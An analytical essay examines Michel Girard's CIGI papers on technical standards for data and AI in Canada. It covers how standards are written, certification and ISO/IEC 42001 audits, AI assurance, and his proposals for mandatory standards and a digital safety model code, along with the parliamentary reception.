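# CIGI's work on technical standards for data and AI, including Michel Girard

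## What technical standards are and how Canada makes them

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) is an independent think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, that works on policy for the digital economy. Its funders have included the governments of Canada and Ontario and its founder, the businessman Jim Balsillie. Since 2018, CIGI has published papers on technical standards for data and artificial intelligence. A technical standard is a published document that sets agreed requirements for a product, service, process or management system. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The papers argue that committees can write and revise standards faster than governments can make regulations, and that Canada should use standards to govern technologies its laws do not yet adequately address.

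Their main author is Michel Girard, a CIGI senior fellow with a doctorate in history who has spent much of his career in the standards system. He ran the Ottawa office of the Canadian Standards Association (CSA) and held several federal posts. From 2009 to 2018 he worked at the Standards Council of Canada (SCC), the federal Crown corporation that oversees Canadian standards work, where he became vice president for strategy. He has since contributed to the standards work of the Digital Governance Council and its Digital Governance Standards Institute (DGSI), which writes Canadian standards for digital technologies. The Wilson Center, an American research institute, says in its profile *Michel Girard* that he has also advised the Chartered Professional Accountants of Canada on data governance. Girard therefore knows the standards system well, but he also has a stake in it, because DGSI is one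 of the accredited standards bodies that would get more work if Ottawa followed his recommendations. Testifying to MPs in May 2024, he spoke of "my process for digital standards" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates, *Evidence*, 2024).

### Standards, specifications, codes and laws

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the largest international standards body, defines a standard as "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A standard can cover something as small as a screw thread or as large as how a whole company manages risk.

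Girard explained to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates how standards relate to law. A law sets out what people must do and the penalty for not doing it. Regulations, which the government makes under that law, set out how to comply, and so do standards. Bachrach, an MP on the committee, said the process "sounds an awful lot like the process for creating regulations" and asked how it differed. Girard pointed to the checks and balances on a standards committee and to speed, since DGSI can finish a standard within a year.

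That reply leaves out the most important difference, which is authority. Girard (2023) shows it more clearly in *Enhancing Compliance with Privacy Legislation through Standardization*, a long account of the Canadian system written for privacy regulators. A regulation binds people because a government made it, whereas a standard binds nobody until a regulator adopts it. Even a regulator who sat on the committee and voted for the text can later amend it or decline to use it.

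Canadian bodies also produce technical specifications and safety codes. A technical specification is similar to a standard but quicker to produce, because its writers skip the full consensus process, usually when the technology or the rules around it are changing fast. It needs only a limited peer review, and public comment is optional. A safety code, which Girard also calls a model code, covers a whole field such as electrical work or plumbing. Its writers expect provinces to give it the force of law, and Girard describes such codes as essentially detailed draft regulations. The body of the code holds the requirements, and the annexes list the individual standards that products and systems have to meet. Codes therefore don't fit neatly into Girard's division between the "what" and the "how", because they contain both. The usual example is the Canadian Electrical Code, which has been in use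 since 1927 and is revised every three years.

### How a committee writes a Canadian standard

The SCC accredits standards development organizations (SDOs), which run the committees and draft the standards. Girard listed 14 of them in 2023, including the CSA (founded in 1919), several large American bodies and DGSI. DGSI's parent organization, the CIO Strategy Council, won accreditation in 2018, and its members created DGSI in 2023.

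An SDO that wants to write a standard first files a notice of intent in an SCC database. It has to show that no international standard already meets the need, that a new one would bring a net benefit, and that at least one group of stakeholders wants it. Anyone interested, including companies and regulators, then has 15 days to object to the proposal or argue that a different SDO should do the work. Rival SDOs can use this period to contest who writes the standard, since the SCC does not allow two national standards on the same subject.

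Where an international standard does exist, an SDO can adopt it as a Canadian one, generally without changes. This is the more common route. At a 2020 event that CIGI organized with the Canada School of Public Service, recorded in the school's *The New Economy Series* (2020), an SCC official said the council had approved 435 national standards in the 2019–20 fiscal year, 65.3% of which were adoptions of international texts.

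To develop a new Canadian standard, the SDO sets up a technical committee, names a volunteer as chair and assigns a secretary to take minutes and make sure the committee follows procedure. The SCC requires a balance of interests among the members: industry, regulators, academics or technical experts, and consumer representatives. Most committees have between 16 and 32 members. DGSI runs its committees through online software, and some have had more than 100 members.

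Drafting often starts from a "seed document" provided by a stakeholder. The committee works through it section by section, then posts a draft for public review. It must accept or reject every comment and record each decision. A formal vote follows. Consensus means "much more than a simple majority, but not necessarily unanimity", and the voting rules require, among other things, at least one approval from each stakeholder group. That requirement blocks a standard that every consumer representative opposes, but it protects a divided group much less, since a single yes vote satisfies it.

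After the vote, the SDO can have the text translated, and it then submits the standard to the SCC for approval as a National Standard of Canada. The committee remains in place and must reaffirm, revise or withdraw the standard at least every five years, though it can meet sooner if the technology changes. Until recently, most SDOs needed 18 to 36 months to produce a standard. Girard reports that Canadian SDOs can now do so within a year, and those working online can do so in months.

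Girard told MPs that balanced committees allow "no regulatory capture or industry capture", because regulators take part and industry cannot fill all the seats. His other statements suggest that balance gives the public less protection than this implies. At the Canada School of Public Service event, he warned that standards reflect only the views of those who put time and resources into them, and that the first edition settles most of the important questions for good. In the 2023 paper, he adds that people compete to be chair because the chair controls the drafting, and that firms join partly to get technology they own written into the text. The balance rules limit how many votes industry has, but they do not fund the time consumer groups need to review drafts.

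### Certification and accreditation

Someone still has to check whether a product or company meets the standard, a process called conformity assessment. Some checkers are more independent than others. A manufacturer can test its own product and declare that it complies, as European rules allow for some goods that carry the CE mark. A person or organization with a user's interest in the product can check it instead. In third-party certification, which Canadian regulators prefer for consumer goods, the checker is neither the manufacturer nor someone with a user's interest in the product.

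A manufacturer signs a contract with a certification body, which tests a prototype, and later samples from the production line, against a standard. Products that pass carry the body's mark. Provincial inspectors visit shops and remove goods without a mark. Regulators retest certified goods only if consumers report systematic defects. A management system standard sets out how an organization should run some part of its affairs, so auditors examine the organization instead of a laboratory testing a product. Since 2019, ISO/IEC 17029, a standard for those who do these checks, has opened more of this work to accountants and engineers, who call it assurance.

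The SCC runs ten accreditation programs to check laboratories, inspection bodies, certification bodies and the SDOs themselves. Foreign counterparts periodically audit accreditation bodies like the SCC. This chain of checks lets a buyer in one country trust a test result from another.

SDOs charge members little to take part and mostly do without government grants, so they raise money by selling copies of their copyrighted standards. Some, including the CSA, also own businesses that certify products, and can put part of the profit back into writing standards. Girard presents this as routine, though it also means that an organization can earn money from testing against requirements its own committees wrote. He judges the system effective for health and safety and refers to low rates of defects that cause accidents, injuries or deaths, but gives no figures. The claim is plausible for toasters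 and boilers, where a century of accidents has taught engineers what to test, but software has no such record.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A regulator who wants to make a standard compulsory usually names it in a regulation, a technique known as incorporation by reference. The regulation can cite either a specific edition or the latest one. Girard illustrates the choice with CAN/CIOSC 101:2019, a Canadian standard on the ethical design of automated decision systems. If the regulation required AI systems to conform to the 2019 edition, companies would know exactly which text applied, but the regulator would have to amend the regulation each time the committee improved the standard. If it required conformity with the latest edition, the rule would keep pace with the technology, and the committee's next revision would change people's legal duties without any new decision by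 the government.

At the 2024 hearing, another MP, Atwin, told Girard that some critics find incorporation by reference in general undemocratic and think it may give officials too much power. Girard disagreed completely, arguing that regulators who use standards also help to write them. His answer is fair on expertise but weaker on accountability, since a civil servant's vote in a technical committee is not a minister's decision, and Canadians have few ways of noticing that vote.

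Regulators also have looser options, such as naming a standard and adding stricter requirements of their own. Health Canada keeps an online list of more than 200 recognized standards for medical devices, which manufacturers can use to show that they meet the regulations. The list has no force of law, and the department can update it without amending the regulations. Governments can also require compliance with a standard in their purchasing contracts. Copying a standard's text into a statute is rare, but Parliament did it once for data. A schedule to the federal private-sector privacy act of 2000 reproduces the ten principles of the CSA's Model Code for the Protection of Personal Information, a voluntary national standard published in 1996.

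All of these routes depend on a regulator choosing to act. In CIGI's *Canada needs its "New Approach" to streamline digital rulemaking* (2023), Girard proposed amending the Statutory Instruments Act so that mandatory standards would count as legal instruments alongside regulations.

Canadian regulations already cite standards widely. SCC figures for 2020 show 6,073 references to standards and safety codes, 1,535 of them in federal regulations and 4,538 in provincial or territorial ones. Because these figures count references, ten provinces citing the same electrical standard would add ten to the total. Girard, who ran the SCC project that monitors standards in regulations, does not always distinguish references from standards. In 2020 he told public servants that federal regulations probably used 1,400 different standards. An earlier SCC count had found 1,377 federal references across 135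 regulations, which suggests he may have been counting references. In 2024 he told MPs there were more than 6,000 standards, or more than 10,000 including those listed in the safety codes. The higher figure may well be closer to the number of requirements in force, because a province that adopts a code also adopts the standards in its annexes. Either way, regulators rely heavily on standards for physical goods, though the counts don't show how well the same method would work for data.

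### Why data would need standards

Girard made that case at the start of his time at CIGI, in the policy brief *Canada Needs Standards to Support Big Data Analytics* (Girard 2018). He argued that most organizations will refuse to share their data until there are settled rules on who owns it, what consent covers, and how to store and dispose of it. Large technology companies get data for free from their own platforms and depend less on sharing, so a lack of standards favours them. Girard added that until the CIO Strategy Council took up standards work in 2018, Canada had no institution able to develop national standards in this area.

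Girard's first full CIGI paper, *Big Data Analytics Need Standards to Thrive* (2019), followed weeks later. In it, he called for four kinds of agreement. The first was on definitions, since two hospitals that pool their records need "admission" to mean the same thing. Metrics would let buyers compare the quality of data sets, and ethical rules would set out what analysts may do with the data. Testing and certification programs would show outsiders whether organizations were following the other three. Girard warned that if industry and governments stayed passive, people would be harmed, and hurried state intervention and a patchwork of regulations would follow.

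The four are not equally suited to a standards committee. Engineers have been agreeing on definitions and measurements for more than a century, and a wrong choice there mostly costs money. Ethical rules put some people's interests ahead of others', a choice people usually expect elected politicians to make. Girard's answer in 2019 was that broad participation and transparent negotiation would build support for the rules and so compliance with them.

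The history of computing complicates this argument. Girard recounts that the established bodies were too slow for the personal computer and the internet, and private consortia of companies wrote roughly 60% of information technology standards. Few of these consortia made room for the public, yet they produced the USB connection and HTML, the language of web pages, and the technology spread quickly. Girard replies that these groups were solving compatibility problems, and that privacy and fairness need a process people will trust, even if it is "plodding".

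The formal standards bodies have since begun working in the field. ISO and the older International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology, run a joint committee on information technology. Its subcommittee SC 42 writes international standards for AI. Girard's 2023 paper lists SC 42 working groups on terminology, big data, trustworthiness and practical uses, a list similar to his from 2019. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional association that produced the Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards, has a 7000 series on ethical questions such as algorithmic bias.

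ISO/IEC 42001, proposed by Canada and published in December 2023, is the most important SC 42 standard for organizations using AI. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines that an organization of any size uses to control the AI it builds or uses. The SCC official at the Canada School of Public Service event expected it to do for AI what ISO 27001 had done for information security. An auditor can certify that a company meets the standard, but the certificate covers how the company manages its AI, and a company can hold one without anyone having tested a particular model for accuracy or bias.

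## Standards for sharing data and for checking AI systems

In 2018, the Economic Strategy Tables, six panels of industry leaders set up by the federal government, reported on how to make Canada more competitive. The agri-food panel complained that farms and food companies collected large amounts of data but stored it in different formats on different platforms, which made it hard to combine. Girard (2019) based a proposal on this complaint in *Standards for the Digital Economy*. He wrote that Canada had no data value chains, his term for the linked steps of collecting, sharing and analyzing data across several organizations. Nearly all data analysis happened within single organizations, and he expected standards to get data moving between them.

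### From the farm sensor to the buyer

Girard divides the chain into three segments and expects a different profession to run each one. Data engineers would collect and grade the data, data controllers would manage access to it, and data scientists and AI specialists would analyze it. ("Data controller" is a confusing choice, because in European privacy law it means the organization that decides why and how to process personal data.)

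His worked example is a hypothetical food supply chain that runs from weather services and farm suppliers to shops and waste disposal. It builds on the agri-food panel's idea of putting sensors on transport and handling equipment so that AI could find bottlenecks.

Suppose a sensor in a field records growing conditions. Nobody else can use the readings without metadata, which is information about the data, such as the instrument, location and units. The readings also need a quality grade, so that a buyer can distinguish a well-maintained weather station's data from a cheap probe's. The farm then has to tag the data with its owner, authorize its release and set a price. A standard can supply the format for the ownership tag, but a contract or law must determine whether the farmer or the sensor company owns the readings.

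The crop then moves through handlers and carriers, who record its condition and how long it waits. Girard wants new "data access organizations" to manage this middle segment. Such a body could leave each data set where it is and admit approved users, or copy everything into a shared pool. Either way, the participants need a common interface that lets one company's software request data from another's. Girard notes that more than 450 competing platforms for internet-connected devices were on the market in 2018, so a farm and a railway could easily have bought incompatible ones. The organization would also remove personal information and enforce the rules on reuse. If an analyst received the records to predict rail delays, for example, the rules would determine whether the analyst could also sell them to a commodity trader.

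At the far end of the chain, a small AI firm might combine the records and tell the buyer when a shipment will arrive. Processors and shops would send data on sales and waste back to the farmers. The participants would have to agree on who owns the resulting algorithm, and Girard suggests they could pool the rights.

Standards bodies have since written parts of this architecture. A list in *Mastering Digital Assurance in the Age of AI*, a guide from Ontario's accounting body, CPA Ontario, includes a technical specification for tracing canola through the Canadian supply chain and a national standard on third-party access to data. The list does not show how many companies use them.

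### Why organizations keep data to themselves

The proposal assumes that uncertainty about the rules stops organizations from sharing data. The Mowat Centre (2019), another Canadian think tank, went further, writing that without robust standards such exchanges "will simply not occur". Girard's brief includes no survey of companies, or comparison of sectors with and without standards, to support the assumption.

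Commercial secrecy is an obvious rival explanation. A railway's delay records would be useful to its competitors and to any customer negotiating a lower rate. A common format would make those records easier to share, but it wouldn't give the railway a reason to share them. Girard himself says that large technology companies gather their own data while start-ups search for it, a point he repeated in a newspaper article summarized in IAPP's *Op-ed*. This partly supports the secrecy explanation, because if exclusive data gives a company an advantage, companies that have it will want to keep it exclusive.

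Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, though, because according to the 2019 brief, organizations also struggle to share data between their own branches, which rarely compete. A lack of skills may explain more of that difficulty. Girard (2020), in *Helping Organizations Master Data Governance*, observed that many data projects fail because staff are not equipped to grade and label data or manage access to it. A standard could set out what staff should do, but the organization would still have to pay for the work.

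Compliance is another cost. Digital Supercluster's *Data Use and Sharing* (2023), a guide from a federally backed industry group, advises companies to consult a lawyer or another knowledgeable professional before entering any data-sharing arrangement. Girard reports that fines under the European Union's privacy regulation, the GDPR, came to €1.64 billion in 2022, 50% more than the year before. Those fines cover all kinds of privacy violations, not just those that involve sharing data. The risk of handling personal data is large enough that *Mastering Digital Technologies, Governance, and Value Chains*, University of Toronto Mississauga's summary of a seminar Girard gave, raises the possibility that some data has negative value. A company that holds such data would be right to refuse to share it, no matter how good the standards were.

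Standards can reduce this cost. ISO/IEC 23751, for example, gives companies a framework for data-sharing agreements, which should save some legal work. A Canadian expert committee listed about 20 international standards that help with GDPR compliance, but warned that following them would not be enough.

Compliance probably matters most in health care, where the data is personal, and secrecy probably matters most in supply chains such as agri-food, where much of the data isn't personal. Both need common formats and definitions, because nobody can combine data they can't read, but the evidence doesn't show that these would be enough. Scientific data would make a useful test, since researchers usually have fewer trade secrets to protect. But a report from the Government of Canada (2025) still calls for scientific data that different systems can use and a clear framework for reusing it.

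Girard's 2020 brief proposed a standard for corporate data policies, covering ethics, transparency and trust, because no such standard existed. CPA Canada's *Corporate data policy and its elements* lists eleven elements of such a policy, including who owns the data, who may see it, when staff may use AI and which country the servers are in.

CIGI's *A Canadian framework for data reuse* went further and called for a national framework with federal leadership. The framework would combine standards with data strategies for each sector, certification for the new data professions and a secure network for transmitting data. This plan is more convincing than the 2019 one because it doesn't rely on standards alone, though it would cost much more.

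### Two tracks for checking AI

Sharing data would give companies more to train AI on, and the resulting systems would need to be checked. In *A Two-Track Approach for Trustworthy AI*, Girard (2022) proposed two ways to do this. Where AI is part of a physical product, existing testing and certification bodies would check it against objective criteria. Where AI deals with people or helps deliver a service, the criteria would also include values such as fairness, and professionals would provide assurance. This means they would use evidence to reach a reasoned conclusion about whether an organization's claim is true.

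A laboratory can test a heart monitor that uses AI to detect irregular rhythms by running it on recordings that cardiologists have already diagnosed, counting the cases it misses and comparing the result with a limit in a standard. The makers of a tool that ranks job applicants may say it is fair, but there is more than one way to measure fairness. One test compares the share of men and the share of women the tool shortlists. Another makes the same comparison among qualified applicants only. If a larger share of the men than of the women who apply are qualified, a tool that shortlists exactly the qualified applicants will pass the second test and fail the first.

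Girard modelled the service track on accounting. Its formal basis is ISO/IEC 17029, whose release he called "a watershed moment". Under that standard, a "program owner", which could be an industry association, writes the rules for a particular field on what the check covers, who is competent to do it, what evidence they gather and how they report.

He lists five elements of an assurance engagement, taken from the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. It needs three parties. For the hiring tool, these would be the employer who makes the claim, the practitioner who checks it and the people who rely on the result, such as a regulator. The parties must agree on a subject that evidence can settle, so "our AI is ethical" is too vague, while "the tool did not disadvantage women applying for sales jobs last year" would do. They also need suitable criteria for measuring it. The practitioner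 then gathers enough relevant and reliable evidence, and finally gives a conclusion. According to University of Toronto Mississauga, Girard's seminar included the caveat that such a conclusion can never establish with complete certainty that a service is safe.

The criteria for these checks are the weak point. An accountant can check the hiring tool against either definition of fairness, but accounting has no method for choosing between them. The product track is also less objective than Girard's division suggests. Somebody has to decide how many missed cases are acceptable in a heart monitor, and it may miss more of them in women than in men. The technical criteria are unsettled too. *AI Assessment in Practice*, which describes a certification scheme built from 38 standards, laws and guidance documents, found that regulations and standards do not clearly specify which methods and metrics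 to use when testing a system. The scheme's developers had to evaluate the options themselves, and identified 95 technical methods.

### The water heater

Girard (2024) acknowledged the main difficulty with his approach in *Toward a Model Code for Digital Safety*, a brief mostly about a proposed rulebook for digital technology. A certification body can test and certify a water heater because the units installed in homes stay much like the one that passed. Girard wrote that "the same cannot be achieved with generative AI or bots" because they constantly learn and change.

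Most generative models do not quite work that way, since the numbers that determine their behaviour usually stay fixed between releases. But suppliers replace models often, and customers change the instructions, data and tools they connect to them. The same question can also produce different answers on different days. A test result for a generative model therefore goes out of date sooner than one for a water heater, and covers far less of what the product might do.

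Girard replies that organizations will need ongoing monitoring and verification, and that chartered professions can supply it. Software engineers could oversee development and testing, while accountants could take on monitoring, auditing and validation. New professions might also appear. Girard has an interest here too, because he teaches CPA Ontario's *Certificate in Trustworthy AI and Data Governance*, which would attract more students if accountants took up this work.

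The accounting profession is willing to check AI systems. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) announced a joint paper with its American counterpart on what accountants could offer. In EY's *AI assessments* (2025), the head of the International Federation of Accountants wrote that accountants are "already equipped to evaluate systems". CPABC, British Columbia's accounting body, was more careful. In *The trust problem with AI*, it said it would be naive to expect accountants to do this alone, and that their teams would probably include AI engineers and privacy and legal specialists.

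AI assurance is not yet a recognized profession. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described the field as fragmented and its work as largely ad hoc. According to BCS's *AI assurance*, a consortium in Britain has set out to explore basic questions, including whether practitioners should be certified or registered. An executive at a Toronto-based audit software company told the Journal of Accountancy, in *A new frontier*, that the company calls its product an "evaluation report" because "assurance" is a regulated term in many places.

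Monitoring AI systems after they go into use is further behind. In *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust?*, Pratt reported on a workshop held by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and the UK's National Physical Laboratory. Assurance providers there said that they did most of their work before a system went into use, and that clients requested monitoring less than any other service. A survey might find something different, but these providers sell monitoring and have good reason to notice demand for it. Girard's reply depends on customers buying monitoring, which few of them seem to want so far.

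### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Most organized checking in 2025 and 2026 has used ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. The Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) describes an early trial of the draft standard. The accounting firm EY assessed how ATB Financial, an Alberta financial institution, managed its AI. Separately, the Responsible AI Institute used its own scheme of about 100 questions to assess one ATB system that made recommendations and directly affected customers.

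Before and after the work on the draft standard, ATB also completed the federal government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which scores an algorithm's risks and the steps taken to reduce them. Its score for reducing risk went up. This is weak evidence that the standard works. The trial covered one company with no comparison group, ATB scored itself, and EY was helping it comply, which a certifier would not normally do. A better score also doesn't show that the recommendations improved.

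ATB and EY found it hardest to establish whether they had a complete list of the company's AI models, because staff use open-source tools and vendors build AI into ordinary business software. An auditor cannot check how a company manages a model that isn't on the list. Vendors also might not agree to the controls the standard calls for. The draft didn't make clear how to judge an organization that managed older kinds of AI well but was less prepared for generative AI. According to the report, accountants' professional codes of conduct might also impede them from carrying out ISO assessments, which would be a problem because the plan relies on accountants.

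Certification has since become a commercial service. In ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?*, the British Standards Institution said it was already certifying organizations. PwC Canada launched its certification service on February 10, 2026, according to BriefGlance's *PwC Canada Launches First North American ISO 42001 AI Governance Certification* (2026).

In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management system certifiers. The market has therefore grown mainly through the older certification route rather than through ISO/IEC 17029, which Girard saw as the breakthrough. Under the general rules, a certificate lasts three years and auditors return at least once a year. That is more checking than a water heater gets after it leaves the factory, but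 far less than continuous monitoring.

On those visits, auditors look at records and interview staff to find out whether the company has assessed the effects of its AI, given someone responsibility for each system and followed its own monitoring plan. If a hiring tool starts rejecting older applicants in March, an auditor who comes in November can see whether the company noticed and what it did. The audit may not reveal a problem the company missed, because the standard does not require the auditor to run the tool on test applications. A certificate doesn't give an error rate or show how a model will behave after its next update.

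The certificate is evidence only of a sound management process, which is still useful to know about a supplier. Some sellers claim more. In CanadianSME's *PwC Canada launches groundbreaking AI governance certification to build Trust in AI*, PwC Canada's AI trust leader says organizations had no clear, independent way to "prove their AI is trustworthy" and that the certification gives them one. KPMG (2026), which also sells help with the standard, describes the task more accurately as turning policies into repeatable decisions, controls and evidence.

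### A standard for AI in research institutions

Matthew da Mota, then a senior research associate at CIGI, chaired the expert drafting team for CAN/DGSI 128:2025, a national standard on machine learning and AI in research institutions. The Digital Governance Standards Institute (DGSI) began the project because it thought the debate on AI ethics had overlooked how libraries, archives and universities were bringing these tools into their own systems. It opened a draft to public review for 60 days (DGSI, *Public Review Open*). On May 13, 2025, Kingston and da Mota were still explaining to researchers how to contribute (*Machine Learning and AI Implementation in Research Institutions*, 2025). DGSI published the standard later that year.

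Lexpert's *First-of-its-kind standard on AI and machine learning in research* summarizes the standard, which sets minimum requirements for institutions that use AI to manage, preserve, analyze or distribute research data. The standard covers everyday uses such as cataloguing and digitization as well as research itself. It addresses risks such as loss of information, biased algorithms, threats to research security and environmental damage. Institutions have to keep metadata and records of where material came from as their systems change, and consider sustainability when they choose an AI system. They also need staff training, audits and a way for users to give feedback.

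Several of these requirements resemble those in Girard's data value chain, but errors in this field can last a long time. If an AI tool mislabels a collection of letters and the archive discards the original description, later historians may never find the letters. Da Mota said the standard would especially help smaller institutions start using AI safely. As Lexpert describes them, though, the requirements mostly concern how an institution runs its AI rather than how many errors its software makes.

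## Proposals to give standards legal or public authority

A university can legally ignore the national standard on AI in research institutions, and a company can choose not to seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001. Between July 2023 and October 2024, Girard published three proposals to give standards more authority. The first would let ministers order mandatory standards, the second would have privacy commissioners steer the standards in their field, and the third would create a voluntary code for digital safety modelled on the building code.

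| Proposal | Who acts | Does a law have to change? | What happens to those who don't comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards (July 2023) | Parliament once, then ministers | Yes, the Statutory Instruments Act | They face the penalties in the law that the standard supports |
| Privacy advisory body (September 2023) | Federal, provincial and territorial privacy commissioners | No | Existing privacy law applies; a recognized standard adds no penalty of its own |
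| Model code for digital safety (October 2024) | A task force of organizations, professionals, civil society and officials | No | They lose certification and may breach contracts that require it |

### Mandatory standards at a minister's request

Girard wants standards to count in their own right as statutory instruments, which are legal documents, such as regulations, made under powers that an act of Parliament grants. A minister worried about a new technology would ask the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) for a standard, which would have the force of law without being cited in a regulation. According to CIGI's summary, technical specifications and conformity assessment programs would gain the same status. In his opening statement to MPs in May 2024, available in English on openparliament.ca, Girard called this "a power tool" for parliamentarians and complained that standards were "merely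 a footnote" in the present Act.

Since 2015, the Government of Canada's *Statutory Instruments Act* (1985) has let anyone with the power to make a regulation incorporate an outside document by reference, including any later amendments. Regulators can generally cite their own documents only in a fixed version and only for incidental or explanatory detail. Those limits do not apply to documents from accredited standards bodies, even when the minister making the regulation answers to Parliament for the body. Girard's proposed amendment would mainly add a formal way for ministers to order a standard, and would remove the need for a regulation.

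Removing the regulation would also remove several checks. Before a department makes a regulation, the Clerk of the Privy Council and the deputy minister of justice examine whether an act authorizes it, whether it uses that authority in an unexpected way and whether it unduly infringes people's rights. The department must supply the text in English and French and register it. A parliamentary committee can then review it and start a process to revoke it.

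A mandatory standard would probably have to go through the same checks, because the Act's definition of a regulation includes any statutory instrument whose breach carries a penalty under an act of Parliament. It would then save less time than Girard hopes. Parliament could exempt such standards, but people could then face penalties under a text that no government lawyer had been required to check against their rights.

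### How the European system works

Girard took his model from the European Union, whose governments agreed on a "New Approach" to product rules on May 7, 1985. Under this approach, as a later European Union regulation on gas appliances explains, legislation sets out only the essential requirements, and the European standards bodies adopt the technical details. For example, the law might require that a gas heater not leak dangerous amounts of gas, and the standard would specify how much leakage is permitted and how to measure it.

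The European Commission requests the standard, sometimes while legislators are still writing the law. Once the Commission has accepted the finished standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, manufacturers who follow it have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume their products meet the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence otherwise.

Manufacturers can normally choose another way to meet the law, though Girard told MPs that once such a standard is out, "Industry has to comply with it", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #124 for Government Operations and Estimates*. Britain kept this system for electrical equipment after leaving the EU. Manufacturers there may set the standard aside if they show by other means, based on their own risk assessment, that the product meets the essential requirements, according to UL,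 a certification company.

Girard also told the committee that Britain approves AI standards by putting them on a list, without needing a regulation. At least for ordinary products, such a list depends on legislation. According to the UK government's *Designated standards*, the responsible department compares a proposed standard with the essential requirements in British law before deciding whether the standard should give a presumption of conformity.

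A Canadian standard with the force of law would therefore be stricter than its European model. In Europe, a company with a safer design that the committee hadn't foreseen could use it and prove that it worked, but in Canada the company might first have to get the standard changed. Parliament could avoid this by making only the essential requirements mandatory, as Europe does.

### The reception in Ottawa

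Senators Yuen Pau Woo and Colin Deacon were early supporters of the proposal. In *Canada Needs a New Approach to Digital Rule Making*, Woo and Deacon (2023) announced that they had invited Girard to brief parliamentarians on it. Woo said Canada was lagging its peers, and Deacon said, "We regulate in decades, whereas technology now evolves in months."

MPs on the government operations committee were more interested in the power Parliament might give up. Julie Vignola of the Bloc Québécois asked whether regulating before legislating was less democratic, since MPs vote on laws but not on regulations. According to the French record of the hearing, the House of Commons of Canada's *Témoignages* (2024), Girard answered that a law has to establish the main principles first. Standards could then respond quickly to new technology, and regulations could follow once the technology matured. Stephanie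 Kusie, a Conservative, raised the cost of regulation to business, and Girard replied that standards could lower it while keeping Canadians safe.

Parliament was then debating a bill on online harms, and MPs already disagreed about its definitions and about what society expects of online safety. Taylor Bachrach of the New Democratic Party asked whether there should be limits on the power of standards bodies, since the proposal would let "an unaccountable body" settle such questions. Girard did not name any limit, but said that regulators vote on the committees, that a standard they oppose as a bloc will not advance, and that they make the final decision on what they adopt.

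Girard said he had met Anita Anand, then president of the Treasury Board, a few times, and that she thought incorporation by reference was a good idea. But the government already uses this technique, and could use it more without creating a separate track. The Act's last amendments took effect in June 2015, eight years before Girard's paper, according to the official text current to June 17, 2026. Justice Canada's *Reducing Red Tape* proposes narrower changes, to the regulations on what the government must publish in its official journal, the Canada Gazette.

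Girard predicted at the hearing that Canada would have no AI regulations before 2028. In November 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* described Canada as having chosen targeted laws and investment in its own capacity over comprehensive AI legislation, so his pessimism about a general AI regime looks justified. The lack of a comprehensive law also creates a difficulty for his plan. If a law has to set the principles first, a general AI standard has no law to support, and ministers could order standards only for the uses that a narrower law covers.

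### A privacy advisory body

Girard's September 2023 paper made a proposal that needs no new legislation. Privacy commissioners already advise individual organizations, but Girard pointed out that they had no joint mechanism for guiding the standards many organizations use. Under his proposal, federal, provincial and territorial commissioners would set priorities, review drafts, oversee certification programs and deal with the professions that audit compliance through an advisory body. Regulators responsible for electrical safety, plumbing and fuels have organized themselves in a similar way.

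Standards bodies would recognize the commissioners as "authorities having jurisdiction" over privacy standards. Each commissioner would still decide separately whether to accept a finished standard, and would keep the independence needed to investigate companies. Approved standards could then be added to regulations or to a list of recognized standards, like the one Health Canada keeps for medical devices.

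The list is the more realistic option at the federal level, because cabinet, not the commissioner, makes the privacy regulations. When Girard wrote, the commissioner also could not fine companies under the private-sector privacy act. A company that ignored a listed standard would have risked an investigation, and perhaps a court case, only if it had also broken the law.

Girard cites the 1996 privacy code of the Canadian Standards Association (CSA) as a precedent. Parliament later copied the code's principles into the privacy act of 2000. Staff from the federal and Ontario privacy offices spent years working on the code with industry, experts and consumers. The code shows that privacy officials can help write a standard, and it is probably Girard's best evidence that a committee can agree on something as contested as privacy.

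The CSA code is weaker evidence for doing without legislation. It was voluntary until Parliament acted, four years after its publication. Because the act reproduced the code's principles, a new CSA edition could not change the law, and the flexibility that Girard values in standards was lost. The act also had to specify that "should", which appears in many of the code's clauses, indicates a recommendation and imposes no obligation.

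### A building code for the digital world

By October 2024, Girard was promoting a voluntary model code for digital safety, which would need neither an act of Parliament nor a decision by regulators. The Digital Governance Council, the member organization to which the Digital Governance Standards Institute (DGSI) belongs, had begun exploring the code that year. Like construction codes, it would state objectives in its main text and list approved standards in annexes.

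Girard bases the idea on the history of Canadian housing. In the early twentieth century, most city dwellings were unsanitary and unsafe. Electricity, gas, central heating and indoor toilets could improve them, but there were no common rules for installing these systems. Model codes began to provide such rules in the 1920s, and the first National Building Code followed in 1941. Girard interprets that code as expressing values, including human dignity, safety, health and reasonable cost, which its technical rules put into practice. For example, people should be able to get out of a burning building, so the code covers fire detectors, combustible materials and hallway width.

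A task force with a secretariat would run the digital version. One working group would agree on definitions, and others would each write a module on one field. They would search for existing standards, adopt or adapt the suitable ones and ask a standards body to write any that were missing. Girard expected the annexes to need hundreds of standards and specifications. The task force would also support new data management professions, whose codes of conduct the model code would cite.

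The council considered starting with digital public infrastructure, the shared systems on which governments and companies can build services. Modules might cover health, agriculture or emergency response. Girard suggested that the task force could then turn to the technologies that do the most harm. A module on platforms would cover transparency and content moderation, and one on social media would cover deepfakes, scams and the duties of account holders. Another could address generative AI.

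He expected the government members to come mainly from departments that deliver services or handle innovation and trade. That is an odd choice for a safety code, because regulators give building codes legal force and often sit on the bodies that maintain them.

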